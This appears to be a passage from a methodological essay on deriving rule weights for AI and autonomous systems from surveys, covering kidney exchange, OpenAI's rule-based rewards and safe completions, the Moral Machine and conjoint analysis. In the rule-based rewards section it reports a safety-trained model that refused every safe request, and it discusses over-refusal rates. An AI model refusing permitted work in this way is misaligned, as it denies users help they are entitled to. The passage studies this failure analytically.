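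They compared the new algorithm with one that breaks ties arbitrarily, in 20 simulations of five years each. Both matched about 62% of the patient-donor pairs overall. The arbitrary algorithm matched every profile at about that rate, while the new one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of the effect was on pairs whose blood types made them hard to match, those with a type O patient or a type AB donor.

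Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and the matches barely changed. The algorithm needed the survey only to rank the eight profiles, so badly wrong magnitudes would have done little harm. A designer who subtracts a rule weight from an outcome score can't rely on this, because the size of the weight determines how many lives the rule can outweigh.

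Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and other stakeholders. Each participant saw each pair only once, so the answers can't show whether people would choose the same way a week later. Using one set of scores also hides disagreement. The algorithm always ranks the healthy light drinker above the healthy heavy drinker of the same age, but some participants did not. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) refitted the answers with weights that vary from person to person.

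### Weights that enforce a written policy

OpenAI used a weighted sum to train chatbots, but took the rankings from its own policy instead of a public survey. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, began with a reward model that OpenAI had trained on people's comparisons of how helpful replies were, without regard to safety. To its score they added weighted features of the reply:

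total reward = helpfulness reward + Σ w_i φ_i

Each φ_i is a number that describes the reply. Most are a language model grader's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the reply is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". The sum has between 18 and 23 features, depending on whether the right response is a firm refusal, a gentler refusal (for users at risk of self-harm) or full compliance. It is a blended objective, and unwanted features should end up with negative weights.

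Mu and colleagues used a language model to generate four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. A prompt that the chatbot should refuse might get an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one reply with the forbidden content. The written policy determined how the four replies ranked. Humans labelled only 518 replies, and the researchers used these labels to tune the grader's instructions, not to decide how bad each violation was. The largest grader agreed with the human labels 93.6% of the time, and the smallest 43.8%.

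Mu and colleagues fitted the weights with a hinge loss. Whenever the policy ranks reply a above reply b, the loss is

max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a))

where R is the total reward. The loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1. Suppose a user asks for instructions to build a bomb, and the helpfulness reward is 2 for the instructions and 0.5 for a polite refusal. The loss is 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5. A weight of −2.5 on forbidden content lowers the instructions to −0.5 and brings the loss to zero. So would a weight of −25, although the fitting procedure also includes a pull toward smaller weights.

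The 2.5, like the weights that ethical embedding computes, depends on how much reward the violation would bring, not on how dangerous the instructions are. In the invented survey, the differences between 27%, 50% and 73% helped show how large the rule weight was. A policy that only ranks the replies provides no such information, so the fitted weights enforce a ranking and don't measure anyone's indifference point.

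As a comparison, Mu and colleagues trained another model on safety ratings from human annotators. The first attempt refused every safe request in the evaluation, because only a third of the safe prompts in the training data included a refusal as an example of a bad reply. After the team added more such examples, human evaluators, who were researchers on the team, compared the results:

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
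|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues summarise each row by its F1 score, an average that treats the two columns alike. Rule-Based Rewards score highest, at 97.1, against 95.8 for helpfulness only and 91.7 for human ratings. But the F1 score implies its own trade-off between the columns. Compared with human ratings, Rule-Based Rewards did 2.7 percentage points worse on unsafe content and 12.3 points better on needless refusals. Someone who thinks a point of unsafe content is worse than about 4.5 points of needless refusals should prefer the model trained on human ratings.

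The appendix also tests weights set by hand: 1 for an ideal reply, 1/3 for one with acceptable but imperfect style, −1/3 for an unacceptable or illogical one, and −1 for one with forbidden content. A second version multiplies these by ten. With the fitted weights, a smaller model avoided unsafe content in 94.5% of cases and needless refusals in 93.7%. The figures were 96.2% and 90.3% with the hand-set weights, and 98.6% and 87.7% with the tenfold version. (The appendix appears to swap the column headings for these two measures.) The F1 scores were 94.1, 93.1 and 92.9, differences within the margin of error, so the fitted weights were not clearly better for the trade-off between safety and usefulness. They did improve the style of refusals, which was ideal in 76.7% of cases, compared with 2.9% for the hand-set weights and 67.5% for the tenfold version.

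Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated over the policy, and leave its design outside the scope of their work. The weights therefore have only as much authority as the policy does, even though they are fitted to thousands of machine-written replies.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

In 2025 OpenAI moved to a different formula. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used to train GPT-5. Earlier models had learned to comply or refuse according to what the user seemed to intend, which worked badly for requests with both innocent and harmful uses. One example is a request for the current and wiring needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model gave full instructions in response to a neutral version and refused a more suspicious-sounding one, although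 both asked for the same information.

The new reward depends on the reply itself:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A severe violation has a safety score of 0 and so earns nothing, however helpful it is. Minor or borderline violations get safety scores in between. A refusal can still get a good helpfulness score if it includes an explanation and safe alternatives.

Multiplying helpfulness by safety removes the explicit rule weight, but the safety scale still sets the trade-off. Suppose detailed instructions have a helpfulness of 1, while a general overview has a helpfulness of 0.6 and a safety score of 1. If the grader gives the instructions a safety score of 0.4, the overview scores higher overall, 0.6 to 0.4. At a safety score of 0.7 the instructions score higher, and at 0.6 the two tie. Whoever decides how severely to mark a borderline violation is therefore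 deciding how much helpfulness can offset it, just as someone who sets a penalty does. Multiplication also gives a completely useless safe reply the same score as a dangerous one, zero. The credit for constructive refusals matters partly because it keeps safe replies above zero.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with the older refusal training and one with safe completions. Outside reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, compared the models' replies to prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies as safe, against 87% for the older method, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The two models were trained with different example answers as well as different rewards, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from multiplying.

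The reviewers also chose which of two replies better balanced helpfulness and avoiding harm, and they favoured safe completions. A logistic choice model could have estimated an exchange rate between helpfulness and safety from these choices, but Yuan and colleagues used them only to evaluate the finished models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still has a heading for safe completions and a section on them for agents, though the 2025 formula may have changed.

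### What two raters can show

The Ethical Decision Head, the collision component for autonomous cars, learned from people's moral comparisons. Mbrice and colleagues showed raters two sequences of driving decisions and asked which was more ethically appropriate. They then fitted a neural network with the logistic formula, using the network's output in place of the weighted sum V. They used 200 collision scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. In each, a utilitarian label marked the action that would injure the fewest pedestrians.

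The trained policy matched the utilitarian label in 17 of 40 tests (42.5%). In about half of the scenarios it chose self-sacrifice, which the raters had tended to reward, over minimising casualties. When Mbrice and colleagues trained the policy on their own reward instead of human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. Because that figure is the highest point of a training curve, the comparison overstates the gap, but the gap is still large. They conclude that the policy trained on human feedback faithfully learned human ethics as people practise it.

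A failure to learn could also explain their data. Swerving left was the utilitarian choice in 100 of the 200 scenarios, so a policy that always swerved left would have matched half of the labels, but the trained policy never did. Neither a preference for self-sacrifice nor a dislike of intervening explains why a car would swerve right but never left, unless the scenarios happened to put the danger to the car on the right. Mbrice and colleagues also report that the reward model overfitted to noise in the raters' choices. Some of the 42.5% is therefore probably a failure to learn, but the study can't show how much.

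Two raters are enough to show that a preference the designers did not intend can affect a trained policy, but not how common that preference is, and Mbrice and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Even if both raters had favoured self-sacrifice every time, the same result would occur in about 5% of random pairs from a population where only 22% held that view. Mbrice and colleagues also did not pick the raters at random, but chose people with no formal training in ethical theory.

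An exchange rate would be even less certain. Suppose we choose two raters at random, and one would break a rule to save two lives and the other to save four. Their average is three lives, the same as in the invented survey, but the standard 95% interval for the population's average runs from about −10 to 16. Thousands more comparisons from the same two people would measure their thresholds more precisely but wouldn't narrow that interval.

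## Conjoint designs and the Moral Machine survey

The invented survey in the last section varied only the number of lives saved. Real cases differ in many ways at once, and someone who would break a confidence to protect three people might refuse if the secret were medical. A conjoint design varies several features of the options independently, so researchers can estimate the effect of each from the same set of answers. The Moral Machine, a website that collected about 40 million decisions about self-driving car crashes, used this method.

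### How a conjoint study works

Suppose researchers want to know how much weight an AI assistant should give to keeping a confidence. They first choose the features that describe each option and the values, called levels, that each feature can take. One feature has to be the rule violation, with two levels: the assistant breaks the confidence or keeps it. The others might be the number of people the assistant protects from serious harm (1, 3, 5 or 9) and the kind of secret (medical, business or family). This gives 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 possible options and 276 pairs of options.

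Nobody will judge 276 pairs, so software draws the level of each feature independently at random and shows each respondent a few of the resulting pairs. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) used six features and eight pairs per person, which is within the range where earlier research found that respondents still read the options properly. The surveys can be large. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 14,239 people each judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI.

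The draws have to be independent because rule-breaking and good results tend to go together in the cases people think of. If the options that broke a confidence also protected more people, a researcher couldn't tell whether respondents were reacting to the broken confidence or to the number of people protected. With independent draws, the options that break the rule and those that keep it are alike, on average, in everything else. The researcher can then subtract the share of rule-keeping options that respondents chose from the share of rule-breaking options they chose.

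Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, named this quantity the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For a rule violation it is

AMCE = average of [P(chosen if it breaks the rule) − P(chosen if it keeps the rule)]

The average is over respondents, the option's other features, and the competing option's features. An AMCE of −0.20 means that adding a violation makes people 20 percentage points less likely to choose an option. Researchers estimate the AMCEs of all the features at once with a linear regression, and adjust the standard errors because answers from the same person are correlated.

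They can also estimate the effect separately for medical, business and family secrets to check directly whether a rule matters equally in different contexts. A difference that is not statistically significant doesn't show that the rule matters equally, since a small survey will miss real differences. The AI hiring study handled a similar problem by setting in advance the largest change in an effect that would count as negligible, then testing whether the data ruled out a larger one.

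### Why an AMCE is not a rule weight

A hypothetical respondent follows the logistic choice model with the weights from the invented survey, 0.5 per life and 1.5 per violation. The respondent chooses between an option that saves more lives and an alternative that always keeps the rule. The survey varies how many more lives the first option saves and whether it breaks the rule.

| Extra lives | Chosen if it keeps the rule | Chosen if it breaks the rule | Effect of the violation |
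|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 27% | −0.35 |
| 3 | 82% | 50% | −0.32 |
| 5 | 92% | 73% | −0.19 |
| 9 | 99% | 95% | −0.04 |

The average effect of a violation is about −0.34 when the designer offers 1 or 3 extra lives and about −0.11 when the designer offers 5 or 9, even though the respondent's values are the same in both surveys. The effects differ because a violation changes the choice most often when the respondent would otherwise be undecided, and hardly ever when one option saves nine extra lives.

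If someone read 0.34 as a rule weight and kept 0.5 per life, the software they built would break the rule to save one person, whereas the respondent would break it only to save at least three.

Dividing one AMCE by another works better, though not reliably. Going from 1 to 3 extra lives raises the chance that the respondent picks the option by 0.21, or 0.107 per life. Dividing the AMCE of a violation, 0.336, by 0.107 gives about 3.1 lives per violation. The survey with 5 and 9 extra lives gives 3.2. Both are close to the true value of 3 because the rule and the number of lives affect choices in the same undecided cases. But with 9 and 20 extra lives, the ratio is 6.9. The first few lives above nine raise the chance a little and the last few add almost nothing, so the average effect per life is too small. The AI hiring study warns that AMCEs share a scale but that differences between them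 are not marginal rates of substitution, the economists' term for exchange rates.

This limit comes from summarizing the answers with the AMCE. A researcher can instead fit the logistic choice model to the same answers and recover 0.5 and 1.5 from any of these sets of levels, if the model is right and the sample is large enough. The AMCE became popular partly because it needs no such model. But an exchange rate describes how people would choose between a violation and a given number of lives, and a researcher needs some assumption about the form of that trade-off to fill in the combinations that the survey did not test.

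### Averages and majorities

*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik, 2022) showed that a negative AMCE for a violation can occur even when most people do not oppose it and every respondent is perfectly consistent.

Suppose people choose between self-driving cars that are either cheap or expensive, and that either obey the speed limit or exceed it to keep pace with traffic. 60% of respondents choose the cheaper car, and if the prices are equal, the one that speeds. The other 40% choose the car that obeys the limit, and use price only to break ties. Against a randomly drawn rival (with a coin toss between identical cars), speeding raises a car's chance of being chosen by the first group by 0.25, because it matters to them only when the prices are equal. It lowers the car's chance with the second group by 0.50. The average marginal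 component effect (AMCE) of speeding is therefore 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.50 = −0.05, even though 60% of people prefer the car that speeds when prices are equal.

Defenders of the AMCE accept the arithmetic but consider it a strength. Voters in an election also choose between whole candidates, so a trait they barely care about wins few votes, however many people like it. The AMCE is a trait's effect on a candidate's expected vote share, which is what most election researchers want to know. Defenders also argue that the share of people who prefer a trait, all else being equal, is practically impossible to estimate from a conjoint survey of normal size, because each respondent answers so few questions.

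Both sides are right about what the AMCE measures, but neither of the quantities they describe is a rule weight. In the example, the first group would need a small bonus for speeding and the second a large penalty, so the figure of −0.05 doesn't describe anyone in either group.

For the same reason, an AMCE near zero doesn't show that people are indifferent. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) gives the example of a survey about admitting immigrants. Country of origin seemed to make little difference in the overall estimates, but people with strongly ethnocentric views seemed to favour some countries over others. One remedy, used in *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022), is to have software group respondents who choose alike and compute a separate AMCE for each group.

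### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest conjoint study of moral dilemmas. The study's website, launched in 2016 and eventually offered in ten languages, collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

Visitors to the Moral Machine site chose whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group of characters or swerve and kill another. Each group had one to five characters from a cast of 20, including a girl, an elderly man, a doctor, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The site varied nine features. Six were the characters' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group was in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. A session had 13 dilemmas,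 two for each of the six character features and one completely random. Since there were about 26 million possible dilemmas, hardly anyone saw the same one twice, so the data can't show whether people would repeat their answers.

Awad and colleagues could not randomise every attribute freely. Passengers can't jaywalk, for instance, so the researchers estimated the effect of legality only from dilemmas with pedestrians on both sides. They also always paired opposite levels, such as young against old or legal against illegal, which makes their AMCEs easy to convert into percentages. An AMCE of 0.49 for age means that visitors spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group 25.5%, a difference of 49 percentage points.

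| Preference | AMCE | Approximate share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on course | 0.06 worldwide | 53% |
| Sparing lawful pedestrians | roughly 0.25 to 0.45, depending on country | 63% to 73% |
| Sparing more characters | roughly 0.40 to 0.60, depending on country | 70% to 80% |

Worldwide, the preference for sparing more characters was stronger than the 0.49 for age, and the preference for lawful pedestrians was weaker.

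The preference for lawful pedestrians was stronger in countries with a stronger rule of law and in richer countries, though the correlations were modest (0.30 across 122 countries and 0.34 across 110, respectively). Awad and colleagues suggest that people in countries with weaker institutions are more tolerant of jaywalkers because they are used to seeing others break rules without punishment. Lawfulness was one of only two preferences that seemed equally strong in the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters, into which the researchers sorted countries by their answers. Still, a weight for lawfulness from this survey would partly depend on which countries the visitors came from.

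Sampling error is negligible, since the estimate of 0.06 for staying on course has a standard error of 0.0004. But the visitors selected themselves, and those who filled in the optional questionnaire were mostly men, mostly in their twenties and thirties, and mostly college-educated. Reweighting the American answers to match the census on age, sex, income and education barely changed the estimates, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. This result is reassuring only if, for example, the older women who visited the site think like older women who never would. The site also told visitors exactly who would die, which a real car could only estimate.

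The survey's documentation illustrates the problem with levels. Late in the project, Awad and colleagues added a few dilemmas with the same kind of character on both sides, such as two groups of women, but left them out of the main results. They expected that giving such dilemmas equal representation would halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species. With visitors' preferences unchanged, the effect of age would fall from 0.49 to about 0.25, and the effects of swerving and legality would rise. Age can't influence the choice when both groups are young, so swerving and legality would decide more of the dilemmas.

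### What exchange rate do the answers imply?

Of the nine features, staying on course comes closest to a rule for the car, because swerving means killing someone who would otherwise have lived. We can get a crude exchange rate by dividing the AMCE for staying on course, 0.06, by the AMCE per additional character. Having two more characters than the other group had about the same effect as number did overall, so we take it as 0.5, or 0.25 per character. The result is about a quarter of a character per swerve. On this figure, a car should swerve to save even one additional person, and the rule would decide only cases where the groups are equal in number.

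I would not put much trust in the figure of a quarter, though the average visitor probably did care little about swerving. The 0.06 comes from all kinds of dilemmas, including people against pets, where few visitors would choose based on the swerve. The effect of number comes only from dilemmas that tested number, in which the additional character was sometimes a cat.

The same average could also come from completely different values. Suppose 6% of visitors follow an absolute rule against swerving, whoever is on the road, and the other 94% ignore whether the car swerves. The car then stays on course in 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.5 = 53% of decisions, so the AMCE is again 0.06, but no visitor has an exchange rate of a quarter. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) offers a way to tell these possibilities apart with few answers per person, by estimating individual weights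 and group norms at the same time.

Lawfulness had a much larger effect, and the same division gives between one and two characters. But the feature records whether the *pedestrians* broke the law, so it measures how much protection people think jaywalkers have forfeited, not how bad it is for a car to run a red light. The unit is also unclear, because a group crossing on red counts as one violation whether it has one member or five.

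A better way to get an exchange rate is to fit a choice model to the individual decisions. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths did this in two papers, using only dilemmas with pedestrians on both sides. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), which used 15.2 million decisions, the value of sparing a group is

V = Σ u_i n_i − (penalty if the car must swerve) − (penalty if the group is crossing illegally)

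where n_i is the number of characters of type i and u_i is the weight of each. This is a blended objective. Dividing the swerving penalty by the weight of an adult man would give an exchange rate in men per swerve.

An earlier version, in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), recorded only whether each type of character was present, so it can't give a rate in lives. But its published predictions are enough to calculate the swerving penalty. In one dilemma, an old woman is crossing legally and a girl illegally. The model predicts that 64.2% of people will spare the woman if the car can do so by staying on course, and 57.0% if it has to swerve. The log-odds are 0.58 and 0.28. The difference of 0.30 is twice the penalty, because the penalty counts against sparing the girl in the first case and against sparing the woman in the second. A penalty of about 0.15 would make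 an otherwise even choice 54% to 46% in favour of staying, which agrees with the small AMCE.

However, the fitted penalties did not fit every dilemma. When a pregnant woman was crossing illegally and a cat legally, and the car had to swerve to spare the woman, 77.9% of visitors spared her, but the model predicted 41.1%. When an old man was crossing legally and a boy illegally, 35.0% spared the old man, but the model predicted 64.7%. The penalty for crossing illegally suited the average dilemma but was far too large for these two. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that visitors recognise what kind of dilemma they are facing, such as humans against animals or old against young, and give less weight to legality and swerving in some kinds than in others.

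Adding six features for the kind of dilemma raised the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 77.1%, close to the 77.4% of a neural network that could learn any pattern in the data. Accuracy can understate the improvement because it depends only on which side the model predicts, and most dilemmas are easy. More important for a designer, a constant penalty for a violation gave badly wrong answers in recognisable cases, even within one survey that used one kind of accident and the same cartoon characters.

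Some of the raw data are also suspect. In one dilemma, over 99% of 649 participants let the car kill four people to spare a dog and three cats. Both the choice model and the neural network predicted the opposite, and Agrawal and colleagues treat the result as noise. Random error is very unlikely to produce such agreement among independent participants, so something probably went wrong in the data collection. Anyone using this dataset should look for similar cases before fitting weights to it.

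### Would people rather treat everyone equally?

The Moral Machine always made visitors choose who would die. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that this makes people look as if they want cars to discriminate. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about general policies, one feature at a time. Some had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and one that kills women to save men. Others could also choose a car that treats the two groups equally.

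When respondents had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but 97.9% chose to treat them equally when that was an option. The two results are compatible because if nearly everyone thinks a car should ignore sex, but the survey doesn't offer that answer, a very slight leaning toward women is enough to produce a large majority.

The equality option in this study didn't mention killing, while the other two did, so Bigman and Gray ran a second study, with 843 Americans, in which the equality option said the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). Lawfulness was the exception, with 53.1% preferring to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features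 of the situation, such as how many people it could save, to one that also considered age, sex and status.

Awad and colleagues replied that anyone who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored age when answering. If millions of visitors had done so, the AMCE for age would have been zero. The point is fair because most dilemmas differed in several ways, which gave people something else to decide by. Awad and colleagues also argued that wording explains part of the result, since the equality option could just as accurately be worded to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Even the milder change of wording between Bigman and Gray's first two studies reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

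Their main evidence was previously unpublished data. After finishing a session, visitors could open a page with one slider for each feature and show how much it ought to matter. The midpoint meant treating both sides equally. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, most favoured sparing humans, larger groups, the young and lawful pedestrians. The midpoint was the most common answer for staying on course, sparing pedestrians, fitness and sex. Only social status showed a clear conflict, because people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but wanted equal treatment on the slider.

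The sliders are weaker evidence than the number of users suggests, because each started at a position that the site had estimated from the person's own choices, so someone who moved it only slightly would seem to confirm the original result. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis for each slider with only the people who had moved it, but this doesn't remove the influence of the starting position, as random starting positions would have. The sliders do show that people were willing to overrule their own choices, at least on status. The slider responses can't be used as weights, though, because they are importance ratings, which barely respond to how much is at stake.

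The two groups disagree less than the exchange suggests about the features that matter to a rule weight. The preference for sparing more people appears with every method, and this was the only question in Bigman and Gray's first study on which equal treatment was not the most common answer. The preference for staying on course is weak in both the dilemmas and the sliders, and most people in Bigman and Gray's first study did not insist on it. These data therefore offer little support for a large penalty for swerving, though a minority may hold an absolute rule that is not visible in the averages.

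The evidence that people prefer to spare lawful pedestrians is weaker. Respondents clearly favoured them in the dilemmas and on the sliders, but in Bigman and Gray's first study the most common answer was to treat lawful and unlawful pedestrians equally, and only a slim majority favoured the lawful after the wording changed. So it is uncertain whether most people want a car to consider jaywalking at all, let alone how many lives it should count for. A designer who needs a penalty for the car's own violations would need a different survey, in which the car sometimes breaks a traffic law to save people and respondents can say that the violation should make no difference.

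## Checking answers for consistency: a wartime dilemma with intermediate options

A logistic choice model will fit weights to almost any set of answers, even contradictory ones, because it treats whatever the weights can't explain as random error. It therefore makes sense to check first whether a person's answers fit any stable ranking of the options. With pairwise comparisons, this means looking for cycles, such as preferring patient A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no ranking fits. Freedman and colleagues could have run this check on their kidney survey, since each participant judged all 28 pairs. Moral Machine visitors saw 13 dilemmas out of millions, so their answers would rarely overlap enough to reveal a contradiction.

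When the options contain different amounts of two goods, such as the lives of two groups, economists use a more demanding test called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

### Two answers that contradict each other

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, applied GARP to a dilemma about war. One country is certain to win, but can end the war sooner by bombing the other country's civilians, which would save soldiers on both sides. Two of the questions offered these options, in millions of deaths:

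| Question | Options (civilians killed, soldiers killed) |
|---|---|
| First | (0, 5), (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 0) |
| Second | (0, 7), (1, 4), (2, 0) |

Suppose someone picks (4, 0) in the first question and (1, 4) in the second. They have ranked (4, 0) at least as high as (1, 4), and (1, 4) at least as high as (2, 0). Together, these rankings imply that killing 4 million civilians ranks at least as high as killing 2 million, with no soldiers killed in either case. Anyone who thinks each additional death makes things worse can't give both answers consistently, however many soldiers' lives they think a civilian's life is worth.

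GARP extends this reasoning to any number of questions. It was designed for shoppers. If a shopper buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more, the purchase reveals that x is at least as good as y for that person. These rankings also form chains: if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. As Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states the axiom, if x is at least as good as y by this reasoning, then

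p_y · x ≥ p_y · y

where p_y is the list of prices when the shopper bought y. In other words, x must not have been strictly cheaper than y at that time, or the shopper should have bought x and spent the change on something else.

In the first question of the war dilemma, 4 million civilian deaths would save 5 million soldiers, so 1.25 soldiers die for each civilian spared. In the second question, 3.5 soldiers die for each one.

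The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave function gives every chosen bundle the highest score available. He built on work that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces back to Paul Samuelson in 1938. If someone's answers satisfy GARP, a designer can describe them with a score, but many functions usually fit the same answers, so the test doesn't determine which score to use.

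GARP is pass or fail, but Andrews also describes a graded measure, the critical cost efficiency index, which is 1 for consistent choices and lower for worse contradictions. For the two answers above, it is 0.85. The second answer spares 1 million civilians and saves 3 million soldiers. At the first question's exchange rate, this bundle would have used 1.25 + 3 = 4.25 million of the 5 million soldiers' lives available, or 85%. If we ignore alternatives that would have used 85% or more of the available lives, the first answer no longer counts as preferred to that bundle, and the contradiction disappears.

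The test needs some assumption about what people value. Guzmán and colleagues point out that someone who finds all outcomes equally right could give any answers without contradiction. They assume that saving more of either group is better if the other group is no worse off, and that as civilian deaths rise, people never require fewer soldiers saved for each additional death. Someone whose values don't fit these assumptions could fail the test while being consistent.

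### How consistent were people?

Guzmán and colleagues recruited 1,745 American adults online in 2016. Each answered 21 scenarios of the war dilemma under each of two descriptions of the people involved. In the baseline description, the civilians opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians supported the war (845 respondents) or the soldiers had volunteered (900). Across the scenarios, 2 to 7 million soldiers were at risk, and between 1.17 and 7 soldiers were saved per civilian killed. Respondents picked the option that felt morally right to them.

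Fifteen of the scenarios included intermediate options, which kill some civilians and save some soldiers. The trolley problem has no such options, and neither do most of the surveys that designers might use to set a rule weight. 71% of respondents chose an intermediate option at least once. Those who chose one under a given description usually did so many times (8.8 on average), so stray clicks can't explain the result.

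People also wanted to save a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, even in the six scenarios that offered only the two extremes.

The GARP results for the baseline description were as follows:

| Answers | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Respondents who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
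| Answers mixed from different respondents | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Consistent respondents with one random mistake | 39% | 76% | 1 |

The last three rows are simulations. The violation count includes every contradictory pair of outcomes in a circle, so the median of 61 for random answers doesn't mean 61 separate mistakes. In an example from the study's appendix, three answers create a circle of five outcomes, which counts as 15 violations. The simulation of consistent people who make one random mistake in 21 answers is therefore a useful comparison, and real respondents did better than those simulated people.

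The 59% for people who compromised is more informative than the overall 71%, which includes people who always gave the same extreme answer and so could not contradict themselves. Still, 59% is high for a 15-minute online survey that paid a dollar.

Guzmán and colleagues simulated people by drawing the answer to each scenario from a randomly chosen respondent. On average, the simulated people responded to the terms of the trade-offs exactly as the real ones did, but they were very inconsistent because their answers came from people with different values. A survey that collects only a few answers from each of many people therefore can't use GARP to test whether individuals are consistent. It has to ask each person enough overlapping questions.

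### Consent changes the weight

To estimate how much respondents valued each group, Guzmán and colleagues averaged the answers to each scenario and fitted this function to the averages:

v(c, s) = α^(1/σ) c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) s^((σ−1)/σ)

Here c counts the civilians who are spared, and s counts the soldiers who survive because of the bombing. The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and is above 0.5 if civilians count for more than soldiers. The parameter σ measures how strongly the answers respond to the number of soldiers lost for each civilian spared. The estimates of σ were close to 2 under all three descriptions (1.98, 1.99 and 1.88). But α was 0.49 when the civilians supported the war, 0.61 when both groups were unwilling, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. The 99% intervals for α extend 0.01 to 0.02 in either direction.

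With σ set to 2, the function becomes

v = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

Suppose 6 million soldiers are at risk and each civilian killed saves two of them, so killing 3 million civilians would save every soldier. Sparing c million civilians then leaves s = 6 − 2c million soldiers saved. At the best point on this line, sparing one more civilian adds exactly as much to v as the loss of two soldiers removes:

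√α / (2√c) = 2 × √(1 − α) / (2√s)

Rearranging and squaring gives s/c = 4(1 − α)/α. With α = 0.80 the ratio is 1, so c and s are equal, and c = 6 − 2c gives 2 million of each. The other two weights work the same way:

| Description | α | Civilians spared | Civilians killed | Soldiers killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 0.97 million | 2.03 million | 1.95 million |
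| Both groups unwilling | 0.61 | 1.32 million | 1.68 million | 2.63 million |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.00 million | 1.00 million | 4.00 million |

The rule against killing civilians and the numbers at risk are the same in every row, but the best answer involves killing twice as many civilians in the first row as in the last. Respondents saw only options rounded to the nearest million. Of those options, 2 million civilian deaths is the best under the function for both of the first two weights, so a survey with coarse options can miss a real change in people's values.

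Noise or confusion alone does not explain the shift. Guzmán and colleagues expected people to accept at least as much harm to a group when it had consented to the war as when it had not. In 69% of cases, a respondent's two sets of answers never broke this pattern, compared with under 1% of simulated pairs that mixed answers from different people. Of the respondents whose answers changed with the description, 49% had no GARP violations under either description, and 86% had seven or fewer under both.

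The study is therefore good evidence that most people can trade civilian lives against soldiers' lives coherently when the facts about consent stay fixed. It is also evidence against using one weight for every war. By these respondents' standards, a system with the baseline weight of 0.61 would kill too many civilians in a war between volunteers. Its designers could make the weight depend on consent, but other facts might change it too.

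The narrow intervals understate the uncertainty about the size of the shift. Before the second set of scenarios, respondents read that only the attitude of the civilians or the soldiers had changed. This showed them what the researchers were interested in, and some may have changed their answers because they thought they were supposed to. Comparing only the first set of answers from each group would avoid this problem.

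It is also unclear how much of α is a rule weight. α combines the value of a civilian's life with the wrongness of deliberately killing a bystander, because every civilian who dies in the dilemma dies in the bombing. Researchers could separate the two by adding scenarios in which the same number of civilians die from an unintended cause, such as a food shortage that ends when the war does.

### From a curve to a penalty

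A blended objective for this dilemma might be the number of soldiers saved minus w for each civilian killed. With a constant w, a compromise can be a best choice only in a tie. The score is highest when every civilian who can be traded for soldiers is killed if each death saves more than w soldiers, and when no civilian is killed if each death saves fewer. Guzmán and colleagues prove the same result for any linear function of the two groups' lives. Most of their respondents therefore made choices that no constant penalty can reproduce, as long as the outcome score counts every soldier equally.

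The fitted function allows compromises because its exchange rate changes. With σ = 2, one more civilian spared is worth

√(αs / ((1 − α)c))

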